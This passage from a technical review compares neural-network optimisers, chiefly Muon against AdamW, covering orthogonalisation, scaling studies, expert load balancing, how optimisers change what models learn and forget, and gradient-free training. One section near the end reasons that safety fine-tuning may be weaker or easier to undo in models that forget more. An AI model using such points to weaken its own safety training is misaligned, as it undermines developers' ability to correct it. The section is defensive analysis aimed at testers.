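This matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) but (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the update has lost the weaker direction completely. Orthogonalising G instead keeps both directions and sets both singular values to 1, which gives

[1 0; 0 1]

Now (1, 1) and (1, −1) come out unchanged, so the update moves equally far in both directions. This can help or hurt, because a weak direction may contain useful information or only noise from the current batch.

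Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, orthogonalises a running sum of gradients, called the momentum:

M ← μM + G, O ≈ UVᵀ where M = UΣVᵀ, W ← W − ηO − ηλW

U and V hold the directions of M, and Σ holds its singular values, so leaving out Σ sets them all to 1. Computing U and V exactly is slow. Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration instead, which needs only matrix multiplication and therefore suits graphics chips. It divides M by its overall size, calls the result X and repeats

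X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each repetition leaves the directions unchanged and changes every singular value σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. With the usual coefficients (a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315), the singular values in the example change as follows.

| Repetition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Weak direction | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

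Most versions of Muon use five repetitions, after which the values in the two directions are equal, though not exactly 1. *DeepSeek-V4* describes eight repetitions with these coefficients and two with gentler ones (2, −1.5 and 0.5), which bring the values almost exactly to 1.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Muon is a simplified relative of an older optimiser, Shampoo, which keeps running averages of two matrices, L for GGᵀ and R for GᵀG. They record which rows and which columns of the gradient tend to change together. The update is

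L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4)

Without the averaging, each outer factor divides a singular value by its square root, so 10 becomes 10/(√10 · √10) = 1. The result is UVᵀ, the same as Muon's update without momentum.

SOAP uses L and R to find the gradient's main directions, rotates the gradient to line up with them, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. In the example, the rotated gradient has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adam turns both diagonal entries into ones, and rotating back gives the identity matrix again.

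All three methods therefore give the same update for this single gradient. They differ in how they use past gradients and how much memory that takes. For a square weight matrix, SOAP stores six matrices of the same size, AdamW two and Muon one. At four bytes per number, storing one number for each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters takes 6.4 terabytes, so choosing Muon over AdamW saves about that much.

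### From 2× to 1.1×

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon trained models about twice as efficiently as AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gain held from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Many new optimisers are claimed to give a 2× speed-up. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such claims hold up in a fair comparison, and found that the AdamW baseline was often weak. Several papers had copied its settings from GPT-3, and correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters.

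Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and each of ten alternatives separately, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Moonshot had tested only the lowest ratio. They compared models only at the end of training, because the loss curves of two optimisers can cross as the learning rate falls.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as efficient as the tuned AdamW. On the smaller models, optimisers that work on whole matrices, including Muon and SOAP, were about 1.3 times as efficient, while those that scale each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the matrix methods' advantage had fallen to 1.1 times. Muon did best with less data, but SOAP overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio.

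If the gain really shrinks this fast, Muon would save almost nothing at frontier scale. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the settings are responsible for the decline. Tuning a large model's settings by trial and error takes too much compute, so researchers tune small models and extrapolate. Wen and colleagues thoroughly tuned models of up to about half a billion parameters, then predicted the best settings for 1.2 billion.

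Small errors in such predictions can greatly change the estimated gain. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a loss that is 2 per cent too high looks like a 40 per cent difference in compute. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for scaling the learning rate with a network's width and depth, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of nearly 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters under these rules, but the gain quickly disappeared when the wrong rules were used.

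This is good evidence that scaling the settings poorly can make a constant gain look like a shrinking one. It is weaker evidence that this happened in the earlier benchmark, because the experiments differed in other ways. Qiu and colleagues say these differences make the results hard to reconcile fully.

### Hyperball and the role of weight decay

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for the shrinking gain. Kaiyue Wen, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang worked on both this paper and the earlier benchmark.

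Modern transformers rescale vectors so often that multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant has little effect on the output. The output depends mainly on the matrix's direction, meaning the proportions between its entries. A step of length 1 turns a matrix of length 10 by about 0.1 radians, but a matrix of length 100 by only about 0.01. Weight decay limits the length of the matrix and so indirectly controls how fast training turns it.

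Hyperball controls this speed directly. It can work with any optimiser's proposed update u:

W ← R · norm(W − ηR · norm(u))

Here norm() rescales a matrix to length 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is W's length at the start of training. Every step has the same length, and after each step Hyperball rescales W to length R.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent more efficient than AdamW, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10 per cent more efficient. The advantage grew with longer training. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across model sizes, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary weight decay, so settings from small models should transfer better to larger ones.

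Other tests were less decisive. A model of 8 billion parameters finished with a loss 0.04 lower than with AdamW, but the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Hyperball cut the number AdamW needed from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon needed 3,325 steps and reached almost the same loss with or without Hyperball.

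*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) also found that weight decay can hold Muon back. When Apte reduced the decay more steeply as the learning rate fell, a model of 932 million parameters reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. But the two runs used otherwise identical settings, which the earlier benchmark showed can favour one method unfairly. Tuning standard Muon separately might have narrowed the gap.

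Together, these results suggest that the gain probably doesn't have to disappear. A gain of 1.2× to 1.4× seems realistic for models of around a billion parameters with good settings.

### Larger models and larger batches

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested much larger models, including one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 3 trillion tokens.

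| Optimiser and batch size | MMLU (knowledge) | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 25 million tokens | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 |
| Muon, 25 million | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| Muon, 50 million | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 |
| Muon, 75 million | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 |

At the same batch size, Muon was better than AdamW at mathematics and about equal elsewhere. Muon also kept its quality when the batch size tripled, whereas AdamW got worse with larger batches. Larger batches are valuable because they reduce the number of training steps, which have to happen one after another. Training on 3 trillion tokens takes about 120,000 steps with a batch of 25 million tokens and about 40,000 with a batch of 75 million. A developer with enough chips can process the larger batches in parallel and finish sooner. Total computation stays the same, so a compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture this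 benefit.

On a model with 72 billion parameters, Muon with the doubled batch scored higher than AdamW with the ordinary batch in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Muon's run, unlike AdamW's, also started with small batches that grew during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

SOAP became unstable at this scale. To save time, its standard version recalculates the gradient's main directions only about every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient when it does. With large batches, the directions became outdated, and training an 8-billion-parameter model failed. Khona and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the directions at every step with the current gradient included. They also changed how SOAP estimates L and R. The repaired version had a slightly lower loss than Muon but still needs far more memory.

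### Counting tokens, time or tuning

Most of these comparisons measure training only in tokens. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, also measured time and tuning, using two small language models and two small image models on a single chip. With the same amount of data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs. With the same training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. AdamW's final lead on the larger language model was under 1 per cent. Muon's update took 56 to 70 per cent of the training time, and AdamW's took 6 to 9 per cent.

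This disadvantage mostly reflects the size of the experiment. Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, count about 30n³ operations for orthogonalising an n × n matrix with five repetitions. The forward and backward passes use the same matrix for about 6n² operations per token, or 6n²B for a batch of B tokens. Muon's extra work is therefore about

30n³ / 6n²B = 5n/B

of the rest. The larger language model had n = 384 and B = 4,096, which gives 47 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vectors have 7,168 numbers and its largest batches have 94.4 million tokens, so for a square matrix of that width the extra work is less than 0.1 per cent, even with ten repetitions. It rises to nearly 2 per cent for the experts, because each one processes only about one token in 64. These figures leave out communication between chips and any work that several chips repeat.

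Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 configurations for each optimiser. A developer who tried one at random would on average get a result 13.7 per cent worse than the best with Muon and 7.5 per cent worse with AdamW. With ten tries, the shortfalls were 0.7 per cent for Muon and 0.1 per cent for AdamW. A small team with little time for tuning may therefore do better with AdamW.

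### What frontier developers had to add

Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) was the first trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. Moonshot found that Muon could make attention scores grow out of control. When a score q·k is very large, nearly all the attention weight goes to a single token and training can become unstable. Capping the scores did not solve the problem, because the query-key products had become too large before the cap applied.

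Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, corrects the parameters directly. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that, after an update, QK-Clip checks the largest score S in each attention head. If S is above a threshold τ, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(τ/S). It leaves the other heads unchanged. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, it halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that training with QK-Clip on 15.5 trillion tokens finished without any sudden jumps in loss.

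Clipping is harder when several heads share a key, because shrinking the key for one head affects the others. *Motif 3* (2026) describes dividing the correction unevenly between queries and keys, since a shared key recovers more slowly. DeepSeek-V4 needs no clipping because its attention layers normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which keeps the scores from exploding.

Kimi K3 applies Muon to each attention head separately, as DeepSeek-V4.1 does. Software usually stores the query matrices of all the heads as one large matrix. Orthogonalising this matrix as a whole applies a single correction to every head, although the heads may be learning different things. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes that GLM-5, another large Chinese model, also benefited from treating the heads separately. Splitting them completely may go too far, however, since moderately sized groups of heads worked best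 in the experiments of *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026).

DeepSeek-V4 still used AdamW for some parameters, including the embedding table and the prediction head, whose rows correspond to individual vocabulary entries. V4.1 replaced AdamW for these two as well, using a rule that repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of Muon's momentum instead of orthogonalising it.

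### Spreading the work over many chips

Muon needs whole matrices, so early versions gathered the pieces of each matrix from different chips and had every chip repeat the same orthogonalisation. Newer implementations, including those from *Motif 3* and Khona and colleagues, assign each matrix to one chip, which updates it and sends out the result.

Luck helped Moonshot scale Muon early. Amsel and colleagues explain that the training software then in use happened to keep most matrices in one piece, though newer releases do not. K2's many small experts also kept its matrices small, and the way Moonshot divided the model between chips spread the extra work evenly.

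Amsel and colleagues designed Dion3 for developers without these advantages. On a model of 7 billion parameters and four chips, Muon's update took 26 times as long as AdamW's, and Dion3 reduced this to 4 times. It combines four changes:

- It does most of the iteration on XXᵀ, which is smaller than X when X is much wider than it is tall.
- XXᵀ is symmetric, so Dion3's kernels compute half of its entries and copy the rest.
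- Each update orthogonalises only some of the momentum's rows or columns, and a correction carries what it left out into later steps.
- The chips exchange many matrices at once instead of one at a time.

In their tests, the loss was as good as Muon's or better. The time saved can determine whether Muon is worth using. If AdamW's update took 1 per cent of training time, an update 26 times as long would make training 25 per cent slower, cancelling a gain of 1.2×. An update 4 times as long would make training only 3 per cent slower.

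### Overloaded experts

Muon can also make it harder to share tokens evenly among experts. Hernanz studied this in models with 55 and 108 million active parameters, using DeepSeek's balancing method, which raises or lowers a bias on each expert's score. With Muon, the biases in the first expert layer had to spread about twice as far apart, and early in training the busiest expert received four to seven times an equal share of tokens.

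The cause seems to be that the vectors entering the first router were more alike under Muon. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0.4, compared with 0.07 under AdamW. A component that every token shares adds the same amount to an expert's score each time, which pushes all tokens towards the same experts. When Hernanz subtracted the average vector, the overload disappeared and the loss hardly changed. Halving Muon's learning rate also removed most of the extra bias in the smaller model.

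Developers disagree about whether to train the router with Muon. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 appear to do so, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps its router on AdamW because Muon made it unstable early in training. In Hernanz's experiments, moving only the router to AdamW made the loads less steady and slightly raised the loss, but frontier models have about 50 to 2,000 times as many active parameters as those tested.

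The problem can be serious in large models. In early runs of Laguna M.1, one version of Muon made the experts collapse layer by layer until training failed. Trinity Large, which also uses Muon, had a similar collapse, and its developers made six changes at once to stop it, so nobody knows which one worked. The problem also occurs with AdamW. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was trained with it, the busiest expert in the first expert layer reached about 12 times its fair share. For K3, Moonshot AI replaced the usual small bias adjustments with Quantile Balancing, which sets the biases directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

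### What the switch saves

A gain of 1.1× cuts pretraining computation by 9 per cent, and one of 1.4× cuts it by 29 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. If Muon's gain was 1.1×, AdamW would have needed about 10²⁴ more operations, or two fifths of the computation used to pretrain V4-Flash. If the gain was 1.4×, the extra computation would have been about one and a half times that used for V4-Flash. DeepSeek would have to train the whole model again with AdamW to measure the real gain at this size.

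The saving applies only to training, because the finished model takes as much computation to run as before. Little outside the training software has to change, and DeepSeek even kept AdamW's learning rate by scaling Muon's steps to be about as large as AdamW's. An orthogonalised matrix with n rows and m columns has entries with a typical size of 1/√max(n, m), so DeepSeek multiplies it by √max(n, m) and then by 0.18. Qiu and colleagues argue that this rule, which Moonshot introduced, is wrong for models of different widths, so the frontier models that use it may be getting less from Muon than they could.

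Developers can change optimisers partway through a training run. Akhtar and colleagues switched from AdamW to Muon after a quarter of the training and got better results on every task than with AdamW alone, though using Muon from the start was better. MiMo-V2.6's developers moved most of the large model's weight matrices from AdamW to a variant of Muon during a later stage of training.

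## How the optimiser changes what a model learns

Developers switched to Muon because it lowers the training loss faster. But the loss is an average over many predictions, so two networks can have the same loss and still answer individual questions differently. In a large network, many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, and the update rule determines which one training reaches.

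### One problem, two exact solutions

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove this for simplified versions of Adam and Muon that learn a single example. Given an input x and a target y, training has to find weights W for which Wx = y. Starting from zero and taking ever smaller steps, the two optimisers reach

Adam: W = y·sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁

Muon: W = y·xᵀ/‖x‖²

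where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x and ‖x‖ is its length. If x is (3, 1) and y is 10, Adam ends at the weights (2.5, 2.5) and Muon at (3, 1). Both give exactly 10 for the training example. For a new input of (0, 1), however, Adam's weights give 2.5 and Muon's give 1. Adam finds the solution whose largest entry is as small as possible, while Muon finds the one whose largest singular value is as small as possible.

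Language models trained with different optimisers also differ. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured the stable rank of the weight matrices in two small GPT-2 models. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, and it is high when the matrix acts about equally strongly in many directions. The average was 66 in the model trained with AdamW and 115 in the one trained with Muon.

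The solutions that AdamW and Muon find are not necessarily isolated from each other. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that mixing the parameters of two trained GPT-2 models in fixed proportions gives a much worse model. But they also found a curved path of good models from the AdamW solution to the Muon one, along which the singular values gradually change. For a very small network, however, they proved that every path between the two solutions passes through a region of higher loss.

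### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the solutions they find. It attributes the usual focus on speed to work on simpler (convex) problems, where every good optimiser reaches the same minimum. A neural network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, but training determines which of those it can reach. For example, a recurrent network might be able to represent a long computation that gradient descent never finds, because the gradient vanishes over so many steps.

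Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. The network ended up accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, an older relative of Muon. They think the difference arises because Adam scales each parameter's step separately, so the combined step overshoots and disturbs more of the network than it needs to.

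Another optimiser multiplies each gradient by a power of the parameter's current size. Parameters near zero then hardly move, so the network comes to rely on a few large ones. This makes the trained model easier to compress, because developers can delete the rest, but it also slows training.

Pascanu and colleagues accept that a designer could get the same effect by changing how the network uses its parameters, but point out that a developer who fine-tunes an existing model usually can't redesign it, though they can still choose the optimiser. They answer the objection that models should learn from data without built-in biases by arguing that every optimiser already has biases, so researchers may as well understand and use them. That reply is convincing, but the digit experiments are tiny, and Shampoo's advantage in them does not show that Muon would have the same advantage in a language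 model.

### Rare facts and random noise

Muon seems to help models learn rare facts. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. The model learned facts about the frequent people almost perfectly with either Adam or Muon, but it learned facts about the rare ones faster and more accurately with Muon.

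This seems to happen because common facts produce strong directions in the gradient and rare facts produce weak ones. AdamW can lose the weak directions, while Muon keeps them. Adam can be as balanced as Muon if each fact has its own entries in the matrix. Wang and colleagues prove that Muon stays balanced however the facts are spread over the entries, as long as the facts' vectors are at right angles to each other.

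Most of Muon's benefit came from using it for the feed-forward matrices and the part of attention that handles values. Using it only there lowered the loss from 3.924 to 3.586, close to the 3.565 reached by using it throughout. Using it only for queries and keys gave 3.893. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward and value matrices store most of a model's facts, so this result supports the explanation.

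The same ability can make a model memorise noise. Liu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with randomly shuffled tokens. Shuffled text has no grammar to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it.

| Optimiser | Next token correct, ordinary text | Next token correct, shuffled text | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 1.440 |
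| Plain gradient descent | 93.4% | 32.9% | 2.310 |

Muon had the lowest loss even though it was slightly worse on ordinary text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so memorising it is the right way to learn it. Whether Muon's tendency to memorise rare material helps therefore depends on how much of that material is worth knowing.

### Losing the bias towards simple solutions

A model trained with plain gradient descent tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data almost completely before it starts on the next. Researchers call this simplicity bias, because the model passes through simple solutions on the way to complicated ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves that simplified networks trained with Muon learn all the patterns at the same rate.

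This can lead a model to rely on spurious patterns, which predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position gave away the answer. They tested the networks on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit. The network trained by gradient descent relied mostly on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied mostly on the pixel. But when they made the pixel brighter, it became the strongest pattern, and the network trained with Muon did better than the other on images without the pixel.

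In another test, a small transformer learned to count in a circle of eight numbers, in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained by gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but the model trained by Muon could not, although it had learned the training sequences. It seemed to have learned each step size separately instead of finding the common rule.

These experiments are tiny, and they mostly compare Muon with plain gradient descent, which nobody yet knows how to use for large language models. AdamW came between the two in the shuffled-text experiment, so switching from AdamW to Muon probably loses less than these results suggest.

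The optimiser can also keep changing a network after it has fitted the training data. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes small models that learned addition modulo 113. They learned it faster with Muon, but in all nine set-ups they later lost the ability to solve new sums. Muon's steps stayed about the same size when the gradient had almost vanished. AdamW's steps shrank, but models trained with it still had the same problem in four of five runs.

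### Fine-tuning with a different optimiser

If an optimiser affects how a model learns, fine-tuning with a different one might disturb what the model has learned. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million parameters, one with each optimiser, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia articles. The table gives each model's perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

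| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all parameters | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all parameters | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Both models did better with the matching optimiser. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices, reduced the difference, probably because it limits how much fine-tuning can change the model.

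The mismatch did more harm when Llama 2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, was fine-tuned on mathematics. The model scored 61.7 per cent after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4 per cent with Muon. Its average on five common-sense tests fell from 63.5 to 56.8 with Adam and to 55.4 with Muon, so it learned less and forgot more with Muon. The two optimisers performed about equally when the model was fine-tuned on code or common-sense tasks.

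Liu and colleagues also got the best results when they used the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning. The evidence is less consistent for models pretrained with Muon, which did about equally well with either fine-tuning optimiser in a larger study.

### AdamW's lead after fine-tuning

That study, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), is the most thorough comparison so far. The team at Carnegie Mellon University did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Their models had 30 to 600 million parameters and trained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model on datasets of school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematical questions from the web (StackMathQA), instructions (Alpaca) and music (MusicPile).

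A higher learning rate in fine-tuning usually helps the model learn the new task better but makes it forget more. Li and colleagues therefore tried many learning rates and measured the loss on both the new task and ordinary pretraining text each time. For each pretrained model, the best combinations of the two losses form a curve. If one model's curve lies below another's, that model can learn the new task equally well while forgetting less.

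Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and data budget. After fine-tuning, Muon's models were still better when pretraining data was scarce, but AdamW's were better when it was plentiful. The table gives the smallest number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW's models were better after fine-tuning.

| Model size | StackMathQA | GSM8K | Alpaca | MusicPile |
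|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 320 | 80 | 160 | 640 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 300 million | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 600 million | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

The crossover came earlier in larger models. At 600 million parameters, AdamW was ahead on all four datasets once the budget reached 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla rule recommends. Each budget was twice the previous one, so the crossover points are only accurate to within a factor of two, but the downward trend is much larger than that. Li and colleagues suggest the trend arose because, as models grew, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank and its models forgot more than AdamW's for the same amount of learning.

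The reversal also remained when the team chose the pretraining learning rate for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. With models of 60 million parameters, they tried mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and penalising changes to important parameters. These methods reduced forgetting and raised some crossovers from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter, but AdamW still led at large budgets, with one exception. Changing the fine-tuning optimiser made little difference to the Muon models, so their extra forgetting seems to come from pretraining.

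### Why the Muon models might forget more

Li and colleagues' explanation is based on how easily a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They measure this with the margin-to-spread ratio:

(score of the right token − average score of the wrong tokens) / standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores

Suppose the right token scores 10. If three wrong tokens score 3, 4 and 5, the ratio is 7.3. If they score 0, 4 and 8, the average is the same but the ratio is only 1.8, and a much smaller change could put a wrong token first.

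They then analyse a single matrix that stores N facts as pairs of random vectors of length d, with γ = N/d as the data budget. After one training step, when d and γ are large, the ratios are approximately

gradient descent: √(d/γ) · (1 − 1/γ)

Muon: (8/3π) · √(d/γ) · (1 − 1/(10γ))

Muon has the higher ratio when γ is small, but gradient descent overtakes it as γ grows and ends up about 18 per cent higher. This does not directly explain AdamW's lead, because a simplified AdamW still had a lower ratio than Muon in the same test at the largest budget tried.

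The measurements on real language models are better evidence. AdamW's ratio started below Muon's and overtook it as the data budget grew. Across 72 models, those with higher ratios tolerated more random noise in their parameters. But even at small data budgets, where Muon's ratio was higher, noise raised the loss of Muon models more than that of AdamW models, so the ratio can't be the whole explanation.

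### From 600 million parameters to 1.6 trillion

Li and colleagues tested only dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters, so it isn't clear how their crossover applies to a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on about 21 tokens per parameter if all 1.6 trillion count, but about 670 if only the active ones do. Both figures are above every crossover for the 600-million-parameter models. If the trend continued, V4-Pro would be well inside the range where AdamW does better, but that means extrapolating from models with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The team also trained the 600-million-parameter models on at most 40 tokens per parameter.

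The training methods differ too. Each fine-tuning run used 20 million tokens from one dataset, whereas frontier developers combine many kinds of data with reinforcement learning and distillation. Li and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.1 for both optimisers, although other experiments suggest that ordinary weight decay can limit Muon's performance. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 show that developers can fine-tune Muon models into very capable systems, but nobody has trained AdamW versions of them, so we don't know whether those would have forgotten less.

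### Correcting a model that forgets more

None of these studies tested safety training, so their implications for control are inferred. Developers correct models mainly by fine-tuning, so if a pretrained model forgets more for the same amount of learning, they have to accept either a weaker correction or more damage to other abilities. Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might also remove the correction more easily from such a model.

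Muon's other tendencies could affect control. A model that learns rare facts well may retain a dangerous or private detail that appeared only a few times in its training data, which would make careful filtering more important. If all the examples in a safety dataset share an irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrasing, a model fine-tuned with Muon might behave safely only when that feature is present. Testers could check for this by rewording the examples.

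Comparing optimisers by pretraining loss alone would miss all of these problems. In Li and colleagues' experiments, that comparison favoured Muon every time. A developer could instead pretrain small models with each optimiser, apply the planned safety training, and measure how well that training works and what else it changes. The models would have to cover several sizes and amounts of training data, since a test on a single small model trained on little data would probably favour Muon.

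## Training without backpropagation

AdamW and Muon both need a gradient, and backpropagation supplies it. To do so, it needs four things from the rest of the system:

- **Stored activations.** The forward pass's intermediate results have to stay in memory.
- **A backward pass.** This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass and needs an exact description of what the forward pass did.
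- **Differentiable operations.** Every step needs a usable slope. Rounding to an integer has none, and neither does checking whether an answer is right.
- **Synchronised devices.** When a model is split across chips, the early layers can't update until the error signal returns from the later ones.

The main alternatives remove different items from this list.

| Method | Stored activations | Backward pass | Differentiable operations | Waiting between devices |
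|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | None | None | Not needed | Only to collect scores |
| Forward-forward | One layer at a time | None between layers | Needed within a layer | No error signal to wait for |
| Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation | Current state of each layer | Replaced by letting the network settle | Needed | Layers settle together |

### Estimating a gradient from random changes

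Evolution strategies make n altered copies of a model, score each one, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. The estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (1/nσ) Σᵢ f(θ + σεᵢ)·εᵢ

Here θ holds the model's d parameters, f is the score, εᵢ is a list of d random numbers from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the size of the change. Chips working in parallel only need to exchange their scores, because each can regenerate the others' random numbers from a shared seed.

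Over a short distance the score is nearly a straight line, f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ(g·ε), where g is the true gradient. Testing each change with both signs and subtracting the scores cancels f(θ), so each random direction contributes (g·ε)ε. On average this equals g. To find its average squared length, point the first coordinate along g:

‖g‖² · E[ε₁²(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_d²)] = ‖g‖²(3 + d − 1) = (d + 2)‖g‖²

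The 3 is the average of ε₁⁴, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves (d + 1)‖g‖², and averaging n directions divides this by n:

relative squared error = (d + 1)/n

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive the same result for a single weight matrix. With 7 billion parameters and 30 directions, the relative squared error is about 230 million, so the error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. Making them equally long would take 7 billion directions. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient with about as much compute as three forward passes.

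### Why 30 copies can be enough

Despite this error, Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), using only 30 altered copies per step. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent under the best reinforcement-learning method they tried.

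Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain why the error does so little harm. Nearly all of it lies in directions that barely affect the score. If each step has size α, the expected improvement is roughly

αA − α²·tr(Q)/(2n)

A measures progress along the gradient and does not depend on n. The second term measures the damage from moving in irrelevant directions. In it, tr(Q) adds up how sharply the score curves downwards in every direction. More copies reduce only the damage, so they stop helping once the damage is small. When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, the improvement per step levelled off at around 30 copies.

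Partway through these runs, all 30 copies scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. With so many parameters, every random change has almost the same length, so curvature lowers all the scores by similar amounts, and the differences between the scores still show which changes point in a useful direction. Smaller changes produced some copies that scored better than the original, but training went more slowly because small irregularities in the score hid the useful differences.

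This result also counts against the explanation in *Neural Thickets* (2026), which proposes that large pretrained models are surrounded by slightly different models that are better at particular tasks. In that paper, randomly changing the parameters, keeping the best models and letting them vote was competitive with standard fine-tuning. But in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or beat this on most reasoning tasks by adding random numbers to the model's output scores, without changing any parameters. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having varied answers to choose from. Evolution strategies do produce a single improved model, but Dailey and colleagues' experiments show that they can do this without better models nearby.

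The number of copies required also depends on the score. A smooth loss registers even tiny changes, so a few copies can be enough. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used a single random direction per step, tested with both signs, and cut memory use by a factor of up to 12. *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) applied such methods to a model with 66 billion parameters. With a right-or-wrong score, a few copies may all get the same result and provide no information. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the usual rescaling of scores makes small populations worse, since with two copies it turns any difference, however small, into +1 and −1.

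### Similar accuracy, much larger changes

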